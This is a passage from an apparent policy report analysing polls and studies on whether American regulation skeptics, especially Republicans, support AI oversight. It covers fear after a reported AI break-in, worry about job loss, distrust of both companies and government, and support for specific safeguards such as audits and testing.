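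Cultural cognition, the tendency to judge risks in ways that fit the values of one's group, is also an established reason to doubt that conservatives and liberals will keep reacting alike. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009) surveyed more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Some respondents said straight away whether its risks or its benefits were greater. Others first read two short paragraphs, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks.

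People with different values gave similar answers without the paragraphs, but reading the same paragraphs divided them. More than four in five of those who valued individual initiative and respect for authority thought the benefits were greater, compared with only about a quarter of those who valued equality and collective responsibility.

Regulation skeptics resemble Kahan's individualists in many ways, so news of the break-in could alarm people who already distrust business while skeptics conclude that the company's testing did its job by finding a fault. Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI in 2025, but this may resemble the views of Kahan's uninformed respondents more than a settled consensus. The analogy is imperfect because Kahan's readers could weigh attractive benefits against the risks, whereas a break-in offers none. The August conservatives also heard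 what was probably the most alarming AI story of the year and, as far as Engagious reports, did not explain it away.

### Did national opinion move?

Polls from before and after July differ very little, which suggests that the break-in did not alarm the country. Annenberg finished its summer interviews on 19 July, probably before most Americans could have heard the story, and demand for regulation was already edging up by then. Rasmussen's series, which runs from March to September, rose at much the same slow pace.

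In March, Quinnipiac University's pollsters were already describing Americans' views of AI as souring. They introduced their late September results with a reference to recent warnings about rogue AI agents, but the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had changed little since March. YouGov's September report, however, described concerns as rising quickly.

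Repeated questions from a single pollster are a better guide to the break-in's effect than comparisons between pollsters, and so far they do not rule out a small effect. In May, YouGov (2026) reported that 71% of Americans, and 68% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders described, taken in late September, the figures were 64% and about half. Treating these polls as a trend would imply that the break-in reduced Republicans' concern by nearly twenty points. The difference more likely arises because the two organizations recruit respondents and word their questions differently.

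Nuclear power is an example of a large effect. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, caused no immediate deaths. Slovic used it to argue that an accident matters partly as a signal that a poorly understood technology may hold worse surprises. In 1976, and again after the accident, Gallup asked Americans whether nuclear plants were safe enough under existing rules or should cut back until stricter rules were in force. Gallup has also asked for many years whether people favor nuclear energy, and CBS News has asked since 1977 whether they approve of building more nuclear plants.

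| Accident | Question | Before | After | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Gallup: cut back until rules are stricter | 40% (1976) | 66% (April 1979) | 55% (January 1980) |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | CBS News: approve of building more plants | 69% (1977) | 46% (April 1979) | – |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | CBS News: approve of building more plants | 46% (1979) | 34% (1986) | 57% (2008) |
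| Fukushima, March 2011 | CBS News: approve of building more plants | 57% (2008) | 43% (March 2011) | – |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Gallup: favor nuclear energy | 57% (days before) | 57% (March 2012) | 44% (2016), 61% (2025) |

After Three Mile Island, demand for stricter rules was 26 points higher than in 1976. Nine months later it had fallen by 11 points, leaving it 15 points above the 1976 level. Some of the rise may have come before the accident, since the earlier reading was nearly three years old. The CBS News figures have the same problem, with gaps of seven and 22 years between readings.

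Fukushima suggests that not every disaster has this effect. CBS News recorded a 14-point drop in support for nuclear power compared with 2008. Gallup found 57% support both days before the earthquake and a year later, so either the effect had worn off by then or Gallup's wording never captured it. Support reached its low point in 2016, five years after the disaster, when gasoline was cheap, and Gallup's analysts thought energy prices were the more likely cause.

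A jump as large as the one in 1979 would be obvious in Rasmussen's or Quinnipiac's series, and neither shows one. So the break-in has not moved opinion on AI the way Three Mile Island moved opinion on nuclear power. The accident brought days of frightening television coverage and an evacuation, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, had opened twelve days earlier. The Engagious groups suggest that the AI story can frighten people who hear it told well, but most people haven't heard it told that way.

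### Does fear make skeptics want government?

People who see AI as more threatening tend to be more supportive of AI rules in nearly every study that measures both. Bullock and colleagues measured support for slowing AI down through public campaigns or regulation, and for banning smarter-than-human AI, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient machines. Age, income, politics and other background traits explained only 6% to 8% of the differences in support between respondents. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI itself raised the figure to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

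On seven-point scales, respondents who scored 1.6 points higher on perceived risk, other things equal, scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and nearly one point higher on support for bans. Conservatives were no less willing than liberals to slow AI down, and slightly more willing to ban its most advanced forms.

Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted government more wanted more regulation, which implies that fear and distrust of officials push a skeptic's support in opposite directions. In their full model, though, perceived risk had between three and five times the weight of trust in government. If that holds for skeptics as well, fear should usually outweigh distrust.

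A larger study supports the same conclusion. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. In the main part of the survey, a conjoint experiment, each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in their aim (people's safety or technological innovation), authors (governments or technology firms) and reach (national or international).

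People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. That gap was about four times as large as the gap between rules written by governments and by firms, or the gap between national and international rules. People who saw AI as a risk favored safety by a wider margin than people who saw it as an opportunity. Left-right ideology made little difference to any of the three choices. Americans favored safety and preferred rules written by governments to rules written by firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

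Before the experiment, respondents also rated how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Americans averaged 5.40 on a seven-point scale, against 5.59 in China and 4.77 in India. People who saw AI as risky agreed more strongly, while neither ideology nor trust in government made a significant difference. The result on trust contradicts Bullock and colleagues. The difference in questions may explain this, since slowing or banning AI requires much more of a government than "regulation" does.

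The ideology result is unusually relevant to regulation skeptics because Lundgren and Tallberg asked people about income equality, public and private ownership, and the responsibilities of government, rather than whether they called themselves conservative. Those questions come close to measuring skepticism of regulation. But the analysis pooled seven countries, so a left-right gap in the United States could disappear in the average. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned the ideology analysis in advance and labeled it exploratory. They also randomized the proposals but could not randomize how dangerous respondents already thought AI was. As in the AIMS data, people who dislike AI for any reason may agree both that it is risky and that it needs rules.

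In Germany, support for legal requirements on AI depends strongly on political orientation and on whether people think the European Union's rules are adequate, according to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025). The study analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in June 2023 using a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers depend on which others. It classified people by the party they intended to vote for, so its measure of politics may reflect what parties were telling supporters as well as what voters believed about the state. The network was also set up so that politics could influence the other answers but never the reverse, which made an influence of politics easier to find.

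A more basic objection is that the causation could run backward. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argued that people who dislike the remedy for a problem tend to deny the problem. They had Republicans and Democrats read a scientific statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, along with a remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, 22% of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise that much. When it relied on the free market and green technology, 55% agreed. Democrats gave similar answers either way. But liberals showed the same tendency in another of the studies, where people who favored gun control played down the danger of violent break-ins when the remedy was looser gun laws.

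Kahan and other colleagues found a related pattern in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015). People who first read about engineering projects to cool the planet were less divided over the evidence for climate change than people who first read about limits on emissions.

If this applies to AI, a skeptic who hears that rogue AI agents require a new federal agency may conclude that the agents aren't so dangerous. This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale yet. After three years of public argument about regulating AI, most Republicans still called it at least somewhat risky in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's poll. But few voters have had to connect the danger with a particular bill, budget and agency. In the dial tests, conservatives who had heard the whole case accepted regulation only "grudgingly", and they preferred particular safeguards to the idea of "more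 regulation".

In *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans' Support for the War on Terror* (2011), Marc Hetherington and Elizabeth Suhay studied which people change their minds when they feel threatened. They measured authoritarianism, a preference for order and conformity, by asking which qualities people value in children. High scorers supported measures such as wiretapping without a warrant whether or not they felt threatened. Low scorers mostly opposed such measures when they felt safe but moved toward the high scorers' view when they felt threatened.

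On this account, threat mostly changes the minds of people who didn't already agree. Democrats already want AI oversight by wide margins, so a scare should raise support more among skeptics than among Democrats and narrow the gap between the parties. The dial tests fit this account, since the liberals had largely accepted the danger in July and the conservatives came to accept it in August. The comparison is loose, because a low scorer who accepts wiretapping gives up some privacy, while a skeptic who accepts AI oversight gives up some distrust of officials, which may be harder to do.

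Support also doesn't require fear. In the first round of dial tests, participants supported the six safeguards in the script, including government testing of AI systems and a switch to turn them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Fear can also fail to raise support. The 2008 financial crisis barely changed the answers to Gallup's question about regulation, which was about business in general, whereas in 1979 Gallup had asked about nuclear plants by name. A scare seems to raise demand for rules on the thing that caused it without changing people's general view of regulation.

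### Where the demand goes

Even a frightened skeptic who wants government to act may want something other than oversight of AI companies. Fear of China is the clearest case, because someone who thinks an AI-armed China is the main danger has a reason to want American companies to go faster. How many people favor speed depends on how the question is worded. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported a poll in which only two in ten voters chose rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China" over careful development to manage risks to the United States. Republicans were less cautious when answering the Napolitan question, which linked strict rules to Chinese leadership in AI.

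Engagious found conservatives more worried than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men objected that if America regulated itself, nothing would bind China to do the same. Most of those men then supported a binding international agreement. Rocco, in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, reported that Republican voters wanted President Trump to negotiate with China on AI, although the poll came from an advocacy group that wants safeguards. So fear of China can lead people to support faster AI development, tighter export controls on chips, or a treaty. Unlike export controls, a treaty could bring outside checks on American developers.

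In Annenberg's spring survey, 40% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on US competition with China, 4% expected a positive effect, and 29% weren't sure. The negative answers are hard to interpret, because respondents might have feared either that America would lose or that the rivalry would get worse.

Alarm can also turn toward local projects. Between spring and summer 2026, the share of Americans who opposed new data centers in their area rose from 49% to 61%. Among Republicans, it rose from 39% to 54%. This large, statistically clear change happened while the share who expected AI to harm the country did not rise and demand for AI regulation barely moved. A town that blocks a data center is acting on a visible threat, but the company can build elsewhere and train its model there without any more testing.

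Many people want AI companies to slow down, which is also different from wanting someone to check on them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll that month, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down but did not tie this to a safety check.

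Americans who wanted stricter rules for nuclear plants in 1979 could turn to an existing agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been licensing plants since 1975 and could tighten its requirements. No federal agency licenses AI models, so a skeptic frightened by the Hugging Face story would have to support new government powers, and perhaps a new agency to use them, before her fear could lead to oversight.

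## When fear for one's job raises support

Losing a job is easier for most people to picture than an AI agent breaking into a software platform. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his biggest concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagined driverless trucks running on the interstate around the clock. A regulation skeptic with that fear has a personal reason to want government involved, even without believing that AI could go rogue. But the research so far suggests that frightened workers mostly want something other than oversight of AI developers, and that much of what looks like fear for one's own job is worry about other people's jobs.

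### Exposure, insecurity and worry about the country

Theusch's fear for his own job is job insecurity, which is separate from automation exposure. Researchers usually calculate exposure from the tasks in an occupation, so a worker can have a high exposure score without knowing it. People can also worry about what AI will do to jobs or growth nationwide, and a retired person with a secure pension can worry about that as much as Theusch does.

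People are much more likely to worry about jobs nationally than about their own. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany and found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, while only a quarter worried about their own prospects.

Worry about jobs also differs from worry about the economy. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October survey of more than 7,300 American adults, who expected AI to grow the economy but not add jobs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, Republicans were evenly divided on the economy, with 27% expecting AI to help it over ten years and 27% expecting harm. Among Democrats, 13% expected help and 47% harm. A skeptic can therefore be optimistic about growth, pessimistic about employment and unworried about her own job.

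### Two adjusters with the same score

Ruth and Dana are hypothetical insurance claims adjusters who do the same work at the same company. Both vote Republican and think government regulates business too much. Ruth is 61, uses AI for a couple of hours a week to tidy her letters, and plans to retire soon. She puts her chance of losing her job to AI at 2%. Dana is 35, has a mortgage, and spends 15 hours a week checking claims that software has settled. She puts her chance at 40%.

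Dana and Ruth have the same exposure score because the score belongs to their occupation. If job insecurity leads people to support AI oversight, Dana should support it more than Ruth does. A researcher who compared claims adjusters with plumbers would average the two women together and could easily find no difference in support, even if fear had a strong effect on Dana.

A worker's occupation is a fairly weak guide to how much they fear losing their job to AI. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average was 21% in the more exposed occupations and 16% in the less exposed ones. Among people who used AI at work, 40%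 put the chance below 5%, while 10% put it above 50%.

Workers' use of AI predicts their fear somewhat better. Those who used it on the job put their chance of losing their job to it at 25%, compared with 18% for those who didn't. Among workers in the same broad occupation and demographic group, ten more hours of use per week was associated with an estimate 3.2 points higher. At that rate, Dana's extra hours would explain about four points of the gap between her and Ruth. The more frightened users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and equipment maintenance, while the less frightened were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues concluded that workers learn what AI can replace by watching it do the central parts of their job.

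The causation is uncertain, since anxious workers may also spend more time learning the tools. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), a British experiment with 1,041 working-age adults, found that trying generative AI made people more positive about the technology and did not make them feel their jobs were at greater risk. Both results could be right, because a short trial in a survey is very different from months of daily use at work.

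These fears can evidently grow without a wave of layoffs. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in the more exposed occupations as generative AI spread.

### Who gets the blame

Workers who fear for their jobs will want something done about AI only if they think AI is the problem, and they often blame something else. Diana Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, examined the public's tendency to blame trade for factory job losses that economists attribute mostly to automation. Nicole Wu (2022), in *Misattributed Blame?*, used a 2016 national election survey to show that American workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favor immigration restrictions. These policies are already popular among Republicans, so a Republican who loses work to a machine can easily blame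 trade or immigration.

Correcting the mistake doesn't seem to help much. Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, ran three experiments in which she told people about the threat of automation. Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) quotes her conclusion that this did not reduce opposition to globalization or increase support for policies to prepare workers for future disruption. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), respondents who saw evidence that automation was by far the larger risk to jobs still opposed trade and immigration. Perhaps their views didn't change because they never rested on a theory about job losses.

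AI may be easier to blame than factory robots were. Hartley and colleagues list Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Verizon and several other large companies that have cited AI as a reason for big layoffs since 2025. When employers name AI as the cause, workers have less reason to look for one abroad. Some workers may be blaming AI for cuts that had other causes, since Hartley and colleagues could not detect an effect of AI on layoffs overall. That mistaken belief would raise support for restricting AI just as an accurate one would.

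Workers who fear for their jobs may also blame the government in power. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) cites studies in which workers more vulnerable to automation were more likely to vote for the radical right in Europe or shifted toward Trump in the United States. Voting a party out is one way to respond to insecurity, but it doesn't show what those voters want done about AI. Research by Sophie Borwein and others, which Battiston and colleagues summarize in a paper discussed below, found that automation and AI don't increase support for candidates who promise worker protection the way offshoring does.

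### What frightened workers ask for

Political scientists have long expected workers whose jobs are at risk to want income support, because people buy more insurance when they see a danger coming. *Automation and the Welfare State* (Thewissen and Rueda, 2019) supported this with data from the European Social Survey. People in more routine jobs, which machines can more easily take over, were more likely to want government to reduce inequality. But routine work is a measure of exposure to automation, so the result doesn't show whether those workers feared it.

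In late 2018, Gallego and colleagues surveyed 3,100 people in the Spanish workforce, scored each person's job for automation risk, and asked a random third how new technology would affect their own job prospects. About 53% expected mainly positive consequences and 19% mainly negative ones. Exposure to automation only loosely predicted fear. On the better of two measures, 10% of the least exposed fifth of workers were somewhat concerned, compared with 20% of the most exposed fifth. The share who were very concerned was about 2% in the least exposed fifth and 5% in the most exposed.

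Fear strongly predicted support for government slowing the adoption of technology at work. On a 100-point scale, the most worried people scored 28 points higher than the least worried, after adjusting for age, education, income and occupation. They were no more supportive of unemployment benefits or social services. Once worry was accounted for, exposure added almost nothing to the prediction.

Because a general dislike of technology could explain both answers, Gallego and colleagues also ran an experiment. Some respondents answered questions about technology at work before giving their policy views, while others answered questions about trade or an unrelated subject, or went straight to the policy views. The technology questions increased support for slowing adoption among people likely to be pessimistic about it, but did not change support for benefits. Only one group had answered the question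 about their prospects, so the researchers had to use a statistical model to predict who the pessimists were. This makes the experiment less conclusive than a plain comparison of random groups.

American evidence is mixed. In *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (Naked Capitalism, 2023), the economists Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh reported that fear of automation led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution. The workers also planned to join a union, but not to learn new skills or change occupation. Zhang had found no shift in policy views.

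She found much the same in a later study with Anil Menon, this time about AI. In March 2024 they randomly split 2,440 American adults into four groups. They told three of the groups that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively, and gave the fourth no date. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the forecasts raised worry about job loss slightly but left views on retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation essentially unchanged. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly on its own, possibly because people found it more believable than a warning about 2026.

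These studies may disagree because they changed people's fear by different amounts. A forecast that hardly frightens anyone can't show what frightened people want. An experiment on AI would have to make the danger feel close. Massimo Anelli and colleagues tried this by showing workers a video of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for regulating AI and for a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This is the best sign so far that fear for one's job can affect support for AI regulation.

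Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, also tested support for regulation directly. They gave people information about how technology would affect either routine work or white-collar work, and expected the strongest response from people whose own type of job was threatened. On average the information had only modest effects, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly, as predicted. If their knowledge explains the difference, the effect could grow as more people use AI at work, though knowledgeable people may also differ from others in ways that using AI wouldn't change.

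The largest experiment concerned jobs in general. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They randomly showed some people an invented politician's statement about automation and AI. One statement promised growth and new jobs, one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and one combined the two messages. The rest read no statement.

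Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and the warning raised that share by 6.7 points. The increase was 6.3 points in the United States, 10.8 in Italy, and 2.7 in Germany, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. The responses of left-wing and right-wing people did not differ significantly, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to reach skeptics. But when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the difference between those who had read the warning and those who had read nothing was gone.

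The warning also raised the share of respondents who mentioned job losses as a reason to act by 12 points, without significantly changing how likely they thought they were to lose their own job. It moved people over 65 most clearly toward action, making them 7.7 points more likely to say they would sign a petition for protecting workers from AI, compared with an insignificant change of 0.9 points in the whole sample. Older people were also the most supportive of AI regulation in YouGov's March survey, and they are probably more concerned about their children or the country than about their own pay.

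### Worried Republicans

A minority of Republicans worry about losing work to AI. In its spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people how worried they were that AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours.

| Worried about losing job or hours to AI | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 7% | 14% | 10% |
| Somewhat worried | 14% | 23% | 18% |
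| Not too worried | 19% | 23% | 21% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 13% | 19% |
| Not working | 33% | 27% | 30% |

Some of the party gap exists because more Republicans are out of the workforce. Among people with jobs, about 31% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were very or somewhat worried, which is still a wide gap.

Annenberg's published results don't break down views on regulation by job worry, which rules out a direct comparison between worried Republicans and the rest. But the results do limit how much job worry can explain. In the survey, 53% of Republicans thought government had done too little to regulate AI, while 21% were worried about their own job or hours. Even if every worried Republican wanted more regulation, the other 32 points came from Republicans who were not worried or not working, so at least three in five Republicans who wanted more regulation had some other reason.

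That calculation doesn't settle whether worry raises support. If worried Republicans are 20 points more likely than other Republicans to want regulation, and job worry among Republicans rises to the Democratic level of 37%, Republican support for regulation would rise by about three points. If the difference is 40 points, support would rise by about six. Layoffs that frightened most working Republicans could raise it further, but the current figures don't suggest that such layoffs are near.

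People who expect AI to harm the country are more likely to say government has done too little. In Annenberg's survey, 83% of adults who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the United States over ten years said this, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. The second group had only 84 people, and these figures cover adults of every party. Democrats are both more pessimistic about AI and more supportive of regulating it, so party may explain part of the 40-point gap. Still, the gap fits with the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, where a message about other people's jobs was enough to raise demand for action.

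The cross-national evidence also counts against job fear as a main cause. In the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg, support for regulating AI rose with age, education and income, but no occupational group differed significantly from people outside the labor force, who have no job to lose. Lundgren and Tallberg suggested that concern about AI and jobs is widespread rather than concentrated in certain occupations.

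Their result has the weakness that Ruth and Dana illustrate, because occupation measures exposure and can hide large differences in fear. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who expected AI to affect them badly preferred rules aimed at safety by a wider margin, but that could mean losing a job, losing privacy or falling for a scam. The cautious reading is that fear for one's own job may matter to some skeptics but cannot account for most of the support that pollsters find.

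### Would job fear bring support for safety testing?

A model can pass every test for weapons risks and loss of control and still settle insurance claims more cheaply than Dana does. Passing might even speed up her replacement, since companies would be more willing to buy a model that an outside body had approved. If Dana wants to keep her job, she has more reason to ask for a tax on automation, advance notice of layoffs or limits on replacing staff than for these tests. Some of those rules would count as AI oversight, but they would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous system.

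The experiments mostly support this reading. Fear for their own jobs made Spanish workers want technology slowed. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, the warning about job losses slightly raised support for a group of policies that included stronger rules on AI and social media, and so did the optimistic statement about growth. Among Americans, support rose 3.0 points after the warning and 2.5 after the optimistic statement. Hearing any politician talk about AI seems to have mattered about as much as hearing about lost jobs. But support for taxing robots was clearly higher among people who had read the warning than among those who had read the optimistic statement.

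People also seem less insistent on government control of AI at work than elsewhere. Lundgren and Tallberg found that for AI in policing and warfare, respondents preferred rules written by governments to rules written by technology firms, but for AI in the workplace they had no clear preference. A regulation skeptic who worries about AI at work may therefore be content with a company policy.

A direct test would show half the participants a believable report of layoffs in their own occupation, then ask everyone to choose between independent testing of AI models, protection against layoffs and no new rules. If the report raised support only for protection against layoffs, advocates of testing would gain little from talking about jobs. Anelli and colleagues come closest to this test, but a worker could read "AI regulation" as either testing or job protection.

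Job fear may still help AI oversight indirectly, by making it harder for opponents to argue that speed comes first. In a September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said government should treat protecting workers as a priority, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most Republicans and most Democrats agreed about protecting workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Slightly fewer than half of adults gave the same weight to competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them, so the ranking is only suggestive. But the prospect of losing to China weakened Republican support for strict AI rules in the Napolitan poll, and skeptics who fear for their own jobs may find the argument about China less persuasive.

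## Which kinds of oversight skeptics accept

Skeptics who want something done about AI still have to accept somebody to do it. They doubt the government and often AI companies too, so their view of a safeguard depends partly on which of the two they would rather leave unchecked.

### Doubting both sides

In the poll for Demand Progress, 18% of Republicans trusted AI companies to put safety first and 58% distrusted them. In a February survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 61% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Those shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of Republicans hold both doubts, and the true figure is probably much higher.

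Other surveys imply a larger overlap among all adults. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin reported that 71% of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to serve society's interest in developing data centers, and 59% said the same of the national government, so at least 30% had no trust in either. Most Republicans distrusted the companies too, though Republicans were slightly less negative than other Americans about both the companies and the government. According to FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about everyday uses of AI, and the same share were concerned about government regulation.

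People can consistently distrust both companies and government. Distrusting a company means doubting how it will behave if nobody stops it, while distrusting government means doubting that officials would stop it competently or fairly. A homeowner can think the town's building inspector is lazy and still not want builders to inspect their own work.

But distrust of companies can also turn people against a rule if they believe the industry wrote it. In the Demand Progress poll, 74% of Republicans said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, found that 43% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

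### Why people ask a bad government for more rules

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) tries to explain why people in countries with corrupt governments want more government intervention. In its model, people grow up either honest or dishonest, and anyone may start a business. Each business produces between 0 and 1 units, with every amount equally likely. A dishonest owner's business also harms everyone else, for example through pollution. This harm, *e*, is greater than 1, so the business always does more harm than good.

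Without regulation, everyone opens a business. If *d* is the share of people who are dishonest, the average result per person is

1/2 − *d* × *e*

(The full model adds a tiny bonus for honest producers, which only breaks ties.)

With regulation, a business needs an official's permission. Officials come from the same population, so the same share of them are dishonest. Honest officials refuse everybody, because they can't tell good owners from bad ones. Dishonest officials sell permits, and the bribe that earns them the most is 1/2. Honest owners won't pay it. A business therefore opens only when a dishonest owner meets a dishonest official, which has a probability of *d*², and when it produces more than the bribe costs. Half of such businesses do, and they produce 3/4 on average, so the result per person is

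(*d*² / 2) × (3/4 − *e*)

Suppose that the harm, *e*, is 1.5 and half the population is dishonest. The average result is −0.25 without regulation and about −0.09 with it. Although half the officials take bribes, regulation reduces the share of people running harmful businesses from 50% to 12.5%. Aghion and colleagues describe this low-trust case as "Government is bad, but business is worse." If only one person in five is dishonest, people are better off without regulation, because the average result is 0.20 without it and slightly below zero with it. At this level of harm, regulation becomes the better option when about 37% of people are dishonest.

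In a comparison of up to 57 countries, distrust of other people accounts for about a third of the differences in how many steps it takes to open a business legally. The Nordic and English-speaking countries have high trust and require few steps. Distrust accounts for only 11% of the differences in how rigid employment rules are, partly because Finland, Norway and Sweden combine high trust with strict rules.

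The results for individuals bear more directly on skeptics. Aghion and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which asks people to rate on a ten-point scale whether individuals or the government should take more responsibility for providing for people. Those with no confidence at all in major companies were 0.2 points closer to the government end than others of similar age, education and income in the same country. Having no confidence in civil servants made no detectable difference. In a separate survey of formerly communist countries, people who distrusted the government were about three percentage points *more* likely to prefer a planned economy in some circumstances, and people who distrusted foreign companies were about eight points more likely.

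The correlation between distrust and regulation disappears among poor countries. Aghion and colleagues attribute this partly to formerly communist countries that had not yet settled into a stable pattern. They don't claim to have proved that distrust causes regulation. Something else in a country's history could have produced both, and in their model, regulation can also increase distrust, because people who expect to live among bribe-takers have less reason to be honest.

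A skeptic might object that, in the model, bribes do society no harm because the money only changes hands, and officials can do harm only by granting or refusing permits. The model leaves out officials favoring their friends or using AI rules to censor speech, which an American skeptic might fear. The survey question is also about providing for people, which is closer to welfare than to regulation, and the effect is small, at 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

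Still, the model offers a plausible account of the typical Republican supporter of AI rules. She can think most businesses are honest, and so say there is too much regulation in general, but see AI companies as exceptions. She can also have a low opinion of officials and still support AI rules if her opinion of the companies is lower. On this account, her support would weaken if she came to trust the companies more. Before demand for regulation rose in 2026, Pew found that the share of Republicans who doubted companies had fallen from 60% in 2024 to 53% in February 2026, while the share among Democrats had risen from 59% to 65%.

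### Republican support for each tool

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) has the most detailed figures and gives the full wording of the institute's June survey, which included roughly 340 Republicans. The table combines that survey with the May poll of 750 Republicans for ARI. Both sponsors want AI regulated. For incident reports, licences and a new agency, the table uses the closest question that has a Republican figure.

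| Kind of oversight | What the pollster asked about | Sponsor | For | Against | Opposing case or rival option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Requiring independent audits of advanced AI companies | ARI | 85% | 7% | None |
| Shut-off requirement | A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | AI Policy Institute | 83% | 9% | None |
| Required testing | A bill requiring safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute | 72% | 14% | Slower innovation, too much government control |
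| Incident reports (nearest) | Protecting AI employees who report risks to the government | AI Policy Institute | 70% | 15% | Costly legal disputes, leaks |
| State rules | Letting states regulate, permanently or until Congress acts | AI Policy Institute | 67% | 20% | No state regulation |
| New agency (nearest) | Giving the existing federal AI testing office a basis in law | AI Policy Institute | 66% | 18% | Bureaucracy, too much influence over industry |
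| Licences (nearest) | A formal review before wide release | AI Policy Institute | 64% | 24% | Companies test their own models |
| Federal rules | Safety standards that the government sets and checks | AI Policy Institute | 61% | 25% | Standards that companies set and check |
| Pause | Banning more powerful systems until research shows they are safe | AI Policy Institute | 56% | 24% | No regulation |

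Audits and the off switch have the most support, but only the questions about those two offered no opposing argument or alternative option. Support for the rest ranges from 56% to 72%, and so few Republicans were surveyed that a gap of four or five points could easily be chance. So the table can't show whether Republicans prefer a testing law to whistleblower protection.

Most skeptics accept mandatory oversight. In the institute's poll, Republicans preferred requiring companies to submit their models for government review over letting them volunteer, by 62% to 24%. In ARI's poll, 81% would let the federal government delay the release of a system if national security experts judged it a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. Licensing depends on this power to delay a release, though ARI's question assumed that the experts were right about the threat.

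Support for the pause is the least secure. Among Republicans, 56% supported the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 18% did when the alternative was mandatory safeguards, which 69% chose. Yet 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, which amounts to a conditional pause. Republicans may be more willing to stop a company that fails a test than to stop every company in advance.

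Most Republicans apparently see state rules as a stopgap. Only 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely, while 47% would let them do so until Congress passes a law. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to lead and 15% wanted the states to lead. In a Demand Progress poll, 46% of Republicans preferred a single national standard and 38% preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed, but the pollster had first told them that Republicans in Congress were trying to block state laws. Republican leaders twice failed to attach preemption, a federal bar on state rules, to must-pass bills, according to *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), an Institute for Family Studies report on voters.

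### Whom people would trust to regulate

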